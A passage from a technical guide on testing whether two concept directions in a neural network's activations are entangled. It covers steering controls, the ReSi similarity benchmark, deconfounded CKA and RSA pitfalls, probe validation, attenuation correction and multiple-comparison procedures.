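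Several other controls make steering results more credible:

- **Moderate strengths.** Ong and colleagues first found the range of strengths that left the text intact, then measured the effect at five points in that range. A side effect that appears only at the highest strength is more suspect than one that grows steadily.
- **Random directions of the same length.** These show how much any disturbance changes the other concept. They should have the same covariance as natural activations, because in an informal test on GPT-2 such directions had more effect than uniformly random ones.
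- **Values from real inputs.** Instead of choosing α freely, a researcher can replace the concept score of one input with that of another. This limits the size of the change, but the combination may still be unnatural. If natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it.
- **Paths through natural activations.** *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows a surface fitted to natural activations instead of moving in a straight line.

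Researchers should also report how far the intervention moved activations from their natural distribution, and test the intervention in varied contexts, since an artificial change may be harmless in one context but not in another. Staying closer to natural activations reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that a training penalty proposed by Grant and colleagues reduces the overall distance from natural activations without specifically targeting the harmful part.

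### Combining pair scores with cross-effects

A researcher can use these interventions to check a trained pair scorer. The table below is a proposed way to interpret the results. No published study seems to have compared such a scorer with causal effects in all four cells. A cross-effect is a change in one concept caused by steering or ablating the other.

| | Cross-effect | No cross-effect found |
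|---|---|---|
| **High pair score** | The concepts probably share structure that affects the model's computation | The score is a false match, the model does not use the overlap, or the intervention was too weak |
| **Low pair score** | The scorer missed a link, later layers created it, or the intervention was artificial | The concepts appear separate for the inputs, layers and strengths tested |

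A high similarity score with a cross-effect is the best evidence of entanglement, but the same confound can produce both. If the directions for negative sentiment and past tense share a quiz-layout component, as in the earlier example, steering towards negative sentiment also adds that component, which will raise the past-tense score of a probe trained on the same examples. Measuring tense in the generated text would avoid this error.

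A high similarity score can be correct even when steering or ablating one concept's direction has no effect on the other concept. In the made-up four-point example from the start, the difference-of-means directions were entangled geometrically and statistically but not causally. A scorer that rated them as similar would be wrong only as a predictor of causal entanglement.

If the similarity score is low but intervening on one concept still changes the other, the researcher can measure the second concept at each layer. A change that first appears several layers after the intervention suggests that later computation links the concepts, as in the refusal experiment. If random directions of the same length have a similar effect, the link is probably not specific to these two concepts.

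When both results are negative, the researcher needs to show that the intervention clearly changed the concept it targeted and that the test could detect a cross-effect large enough to matter. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, the smallest detectable effect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, so the test could have missed weaker links.

The researcher should also test each pair in both directions. If steering sentiment changes tense but steering tense does not change sentiment, the two results belong in different cells of the table, and a symmetric score cannot distinguish them.

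## Validating a scorer against known answers

When a pair scorer and a steering experiment disagree, either one could be wrong. A researcher can estimate how often the scorer is wrong by running it on cases with known answers. The closest existing benchmark evaluates measures that compare whole representations, but much of its design also applies to pairs of concepts.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, tested 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures for text, images and graphs. Each measure takes two tables of activations, R and R′, from two models (or two layers of one model) given the same inputs, with one row per input. It returns a single number for how similar the tables are.

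Nobody knows how similar two trained networks really are, so the benchmark uses two substitutes. The first, grounding by prediction, takes ten models that differ only in their random seed and assumes that models with less similar outputs should have less similar representations. One test uses differences in overall accuracy, and another uses differences in individual predictions. The second, grounding by design, trains groups of models in different ways and requires that

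m(R, R\*) ≤ m(R, R′)

where m is the measure, R and R′ come from the same group, and R\* comes from another. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliably an artificial shortcut gives away the label, or how much the researchers altered the training inputs to make the model robust. A sixth test compares layers of a single model and expects nearby layers to be more alike than distant ones.

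The table shows results for three well-known measures applied to BERT on the SST-2 sentiment data. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' tables of inner products between inputs, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares their tables of distances. Jaccard similarity checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. The middle three rows show how well each measure ranks same-group pairs above other pairs, where 1 is perfect. The other rows are Spearman correlations.

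| Test | CKA | RSA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.17 |
| Differences in predictions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Altered training inputs | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

No measure was best in all three domains. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Despite ranking first for language, it did poorly there on shortcuts, the test most relevant here. None of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on that test with BERT, although many scored 1.00 with an image classifier. Scores also depended on small choices within a measure. Two versions of a measure that rotates one representation to fit the other scored 0.49 and 0.86 on random labels in BERT, although they differ only in whether they first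 scale each table to the same size.

The known answers are not entirely certain. Klabunde and colleagues checked that each group of models behaved as intended, but they point out that two models can behave the same way and still work differently inside. The tests that compare models also use only the last hidden layer.

### From whole representations to pairs of concepts

The ReSi benchmark concerns whether two models represent the same inputs alike. To adapt it to test for entanglement, meaning whether one model represents two concepts with shared structure, a researcher would replace the groups of models with groups of concept pairs. Under grounding by design, pairs with a known overlap must then score higher than pairs known to be separate. Under grounding by prediction, the score must rise with the measured cross-effects of steering, which is roughly the comparison that Ong and colleagues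 made.

Some of ReSi's measures also apply directly to concept scores. If each table has a single column of one concept's scores across all inputs, linear CKA equals the squared correlation between the two concepts' scores. It would therefore not detect the dependence in the earlier example b = a² − 1.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, come closer to providing known answers for concepts. In one experiment, they generate two artificial sets of representations from factors that are fully shared, partly shared or private to one set. They check which factors a method treats as shared by matching them to the true factors, running dependence tests with a permutation null, and intervening. Training the two sets to translate into each other recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones. However, the experiment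 concerns the same concept in two representations, and a benchmark for entanglement would need to build in a known overlap between two different concepts in one representation.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can look alike just because they received the same inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* by adding so much random noise to the weights of an image classifier that the weights no longer held anything useful. At the first layer, two such networks had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95. Images with similar pixels produce similar activations in an early layer almost regardless of the weights, so all these networks have much the same table of similarities between images.

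The proposed correction subtracts the part of each table that the inputs explain:

dK = K − αK⁰

Here K is the table of similarities between inputs in one layer, K⁰ is the same table computed from the raw inputs, and α is fitted by least squares. Comparing the corrected tables gave a higher score for the trained networks (0.72) than for the random ones (0.43), as expected.

If each network's table has a correlation of 0.9 with the input table, the two networks' tables will have a correlation of 0.81 with each other even if they have nothing else in common. If the observed correlation is 0.85, subtracting the part of each table that the input table predicts lowers it to (0.85 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.21.

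Cui and colleagues then tested whether the correction helps detect real similarity. They compared 50 networks trained on one set of images with a network trained on another, and counted how many scored above the range for random networks. They made the random networks either by adding noise to the weights or by permuting them. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA detected none of the 50 against the noise-added networks and 28% against the permuted ones, while the corrected version detected all 50 against both. Neither version detected more than 4% from the fifth block onward. In the third block, ordinary CKA detected none against one kind of random network and all against the other, so the result can depend entirely on which kind is used.

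The correction's benefits outside this test varied. For models fine-tuned on four languages, the rank correlation between representation similarity and language similarity rose from −0.36 to 0.92. But the correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 0.139 to 0.145. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs' contribution may not be additive in deeper layers, where the correction helped least.

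The correction can remove a confound only if the confound shows up in K⁰. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) created a confound that would hardly show up there. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten classes and others on copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. The networks trained on the altered copies classified them perfectly but performed near chance without the pixel, so they clearly relied on different features from the network trained on ordinary photographs.

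For one version, the researchers arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between classes in the ordinary network. When the test images included the pixel, this version's RSA score with the ordinary network was nearly as high as that between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions were not arranged this way, and it was low for every version when the test images lacked the pixel. Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect, in which different systems look alike because of a confound. They call the dependence on the test images a modulation effect.

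Each image file contains 3,072 numbers, and changing one pixel alters three of them. The confound would therefore barely affect raw pixel distances, and the score would probably stay high after Cui and colleagues' correction.

The pixel arrangement was artificial, but a further experiment suggests how a similar confound could arise by accident. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories, with animate things near one another and, among those, faces near other faces. A network that relied on these pixels matched recordings from the human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. Any superficial feature that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could have this effect. The experiments do not show that such features explain earlier published results, and the researchers say they are criticising the conclusions people draw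 from RSA, not RSA itself.

Later work has mostly extended the criticism. A follow-up, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, calls for experiments that alter the images to remove the confounds. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures identify different mechanisms, and that there is no basis for deciding which of them matters. ReSi cites both Cui and Dujmović, but its 24 measures do not include the corrected versions of CKA and RSA.

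For a pair scorer on text, the counterpart of K⁰ would be a set of measurements for each pair of sentences, such as word overlap, difference in length and whether they share a template. A researcher could predict the pair score from these measurements and analyse only the part they don't predict. But this removes only the effects of the features measured, so crossing format with concept is safer.

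### Accurate probes without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested the common assumption that high probe accuracy proves the probe has found the right direction. They used 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, in an image classifier. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 images that it wrongly labelled as containing the object. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object, so none of its training images contained the object.

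The second probes identified the objects in new images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet".

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the object, such as roads for cars. The experiment does not fully establish this, because the second probe was trained on images selected using the first. If an activation contained only a perfect horse feature and random noise, the first probe's false positives would be images whose noise happened to point in the horse direction, and a second probe trained on them would learn that direction again.

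The other experiment gives more direct evidence. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones reduced the ordinary probes' accuracy from 82.9% to 55.1%. Part of this drop probably came from the images being artificial, since even the best method tested, which trained on object outlines, reached only 60.7%. But that method lost far less accuracy than the ordinary probes did, so the backgrounds must have mattered too.

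High accuracy therefore does not rule out the problem seen with beards and neckties. Sinks and toilets both appear in bathrooms, so before comparing their directions, a researcher should check that the sink probe still works in kitchens and the toilet probe still works outdoors. For text, the equivalent is testing each probe on new templates and topics.

### Five controls for a concept-pair test

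The five controls below are proposals. Each resembles published controls, but no study seems to have applied all five to a scorer for concept pairs.

| Control | Result if the scorer works | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted overlap | The score rises with the amount of overlap | The test is too insensitive, so low scores on real concepts are uninformative |
| Unrelated concepts with a shared format | The score is the same as with different formats | The scorer matches formats |
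| Shuffled labels | Scores stay well below those of entangled concepts | The inputs or the fitting method create similarity on their own |
| Untrained model | Scores are clearly lower than in the trained model | The score reflects the wording, the architecture or an overly flexible scorer |
| Split by concept | Accuracy holds up on new concepts | The scorer has memorised its training concepts |

**Planted overlap.** The researcher gives every sentence two random labels, z₁ and z₂, each 0 or 1, and adds two artificial concepts to its activation:

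h′ = h + β(z₁u₁ + z₂u₂)

The vectors u₁ and u₂ have length 1, and the researcher chooses the cosine c between them. The researcher fits both directions, runs the scorer, and repeats this for values of c from 0 to 0.9. A high score at c = 0 would be a false match. The signal strength β should be about the size of a real concept's difference of means, since almost any scorer would detect a much stronger signal.

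This version plants only geometric entanglement. To plant statistical entanglement, the researcher can keep u₁ and u₂ orthogonal and correlate the two labels. Planting causal entanglement requires training a model on data with a known link. Researchers have tested other methods in similar ways, using synthetic data for metric-learning encoding models and, in Mueller and colleagues' work, controlled correlations between concepts.

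A reduced version of the crossed design for format uses two concepts with no plausible connection. The researcher writes the positive examples of both concepts in one template, then rewrites them with a different template for each concept. If sharing a template raises the similarity score by as much as the researcher wants to explain, format could explain the original result without any shared concept structure.

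**Shuffled labels.** The usual control task for a probe gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* explains that the probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. For a pair of concepts, the researcher can create two independent sets of random labels, fit a direction to each, and score the two directions.

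These random directions may be more alike than expected. If the labels are random for each sentence, the cosine between two difference-of-means directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√P, where P is the participation ratio:

P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are the variances of the activations along their principal axes. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses P to estimate how many directions carry substantial variance. If 768 directions vary equally, P is 768 and the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.036. If a few directions dominate and P is 25, the standard deviation is 0.2, and a cosine of 0.3 would be unremarkable.

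The null distribution must come from directions fitted with the same method as the real ones, because the method affects the cosines. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, the average cosine between different objects was 0.086 with logistic regression and 0.206 with difference of means.

The activations of an untrained model, which has random weights, still depend on the words, their order and the length of the text. The researcher refits the directions and retrains the scorer on this model, because directions from the trained model would mean nothing there. Several random models are better than one, and *Language, Not Code Abstraction* uses two or three, depending on the analysis.

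If the untrained model scores as high as the trained one, the cause may be the inputs or the scorer itself. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes how measures that ignore the difference between high- and low-variance directions make trained and untrained networks look similar. A flexible pair scorer could likewise amplify tiny differences that the model never uses.

The training and test sets should be split by concept rather than by pair. With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs, and if a random fifth of them go in the test set, almost every concept in that set also appears in the training pairs. The scorer can then do well by learning which concepts tend to match. Ravichander's scorer had this problem and did little better than guessing when both words were new.

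Setting aside five whole concepts avoids the problem, at the cost of most of the test pairs:

| Concepts in the pair | Number of pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the 15 training concepts | 105 | Training |
| One training concept, one new | 75 | Neither, or a separate intermediate test |
| Both new | 10 | Testing |

Ten test pairs are too few for a precise result, so the researcher should repeat the split with different concepts or collect more of them. Near-synonyms such as "joy" and "happiness" should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test set would include a concept that is not really new.

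### Correcting for noisy directions

Estimation noise usually makes two directions look less alike than they are. Suppose the observed cosine between two concept directions is 0.4. When the researcher refits each direction on new examples, the first has a cosine of 0.5 with its refit and the second has one of 0.8. The classical correction for attenuation, which psychologists developed for test scores, divides the observed value by the square root of the product of these reliabilities:

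0.4 / √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

To see why, write an estimated direction as v + e, where v is the true direction and e is random error. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, independent errors are usually almost orthogonal to each other and to the true directions. The cosine between two refits is then about

r = ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + ‖e‖²)

The errors add almost nothing to the dot product between the vectors for two different concepts, but they lengthen both vectors, so the observed cosine is about √(r₁r₂) times the true one.

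The correction depends on three assumptions:

- **The two concepts have independent errors.** If both directions come from the same sentences, chance features of those sentences can affect both and raise or lower the observed cosine. Using separate sentences for each concept avoids this.
- **The refits use separate examples, and as many of them as the original fits.** Reusing examples makes the refits agree too well, so the correction is too small. Splitting the data in half has the opposite effect, because smaller samples are noisier. If 0.5 and 0.8 came from halves of the data but 0.4 came from all of it, the reliabilities for the full data would be about 0.67 and 0.89, and the corrected cosine would be 0.52.
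- **The errors are random.** A layout that all the positive examples share will appear in every refit, so the refits will agree and the correction will treat the layout as part of the concept.

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy. In Noël's experiment, directions for one concept had a cosine of 0.9995 when the wording stayed the same, but 0.37 when it changed. If two concepts have an observed cosine of 0.3, correcting it with a reliability of 0.9995 for both concepts leaves it at 0.30, while correcting it with 0.37 raises it to 0.81. The lower reliability is appropriate if the aim is to compare the concepts apart from any particular wording, and if the wordings of the two concepts vary independently.

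The corrected cosine is also sensitive to errors in the reliabilities. If the first reliability were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the corrected cosine would be 0.82, and noisy estimates can push it above 1. The correction estimates the size of the overlap but adds no evidence that an overlap exists, because it enlarges the uncertainty along with the cosine. A test of whether the overlap is zero should therefore use the uncorrected cosine.

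### Testing all pairs of twenty probes

Even a well-calibrated test gives many false matches when a researcher applies it to every pair. Suppose 10 of the 190 pairs from 20 probes are entangled, and the test detects 80% of entangled pairs with a false positive rate of 5%. On average, it will flag 8 entangled pairs and 9 that are not entangled.

| | Pairs | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| Truly entangled | 10 | 8 |
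| Not entangled | 180 | 9 |
| Total | 190 | 17 |

More than half of the 17 expected matches are false. Sharing probes does not change these averages, but it makes the number of false matches less predictable. Each probe belongs to 19 pairs, so a single probe that has learned the prompt format could produce many false matches, while another set of probes might produce hardly any. If the pairs were independent, the number of false matches would have a standard deviation of only about 3.

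The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. It keeps the chance of any false match below 5% no matter how the pairs depend on one another. But for a one-sided test with normally distributed errors, the stricter threshold would cut the chance of detecting an entangled pair from 80% to about 16%. Restoring it to 80% would take about three times as much data.

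A permutation test can take the shared probes into account directly:

1. Shuffle the labels of every concept independently and refit all 20 probes.
2. Score all 190 pairs and record only the highest score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Count a real pair as a match only if its score exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

Each round refits each probe once and uses it in all 19 of its pairs, so the recorded maxima reflect the same dependence as the real scores. If the pairs are strongly dependent, the threshold can be lower than Bonferroni's. A researcher who picks the best layer for each pair must redo that selection in every round. The scores should have similar null distributions for all pairs, since otherwise a few noisy probes will set the threshold for every pair. Converting each score to a p-value and recording the smallest p-value in each round solves this.

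The threshold is for testing the hypothesis that the labels carry no information. Real but unrelated concepts can overlap more than random labels do, for instance because their examples share a topic or format, so the controls above are still necessary.

Requiring fewer than one false match in 20 experiments may be too strict for an exploratory search. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure instead keeps the expected share of false matches below 5%, whatever the dependence between pairs. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most

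0.05k / (190 × 5.83)

where 5.83 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/190. The first k pairs count as matches. For eight matches, the eighth smallest p-value must be no more than about 0.00036.

Shared probes also make the 190 pairs dependent on one another, so treating the pairs as independent would overstate the certainty of a general claim like "emotion concepts are more entangled than grammatical ones." *Statistical inference on representational geometries* presents a method that treats the experimental conditions as a random sample, so that conclusions extend to conditions outside the experiment. In a test of concept pairs, the concepts are the conditions, so the researcher should resample whole concepts along with all their pairs. If a resample contains the same concept twice, the researcher has to leave out the pair formed by its two copies.

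Another option is to retest the 17 matches on new data. With the same power and false positive rate, about 6.4 of the 8 true matches and 0.45 of the 9 false ones would pass again. The new data should use different templates and topics, because a false match caused by a shared format is otherwise just as likely to pass again.
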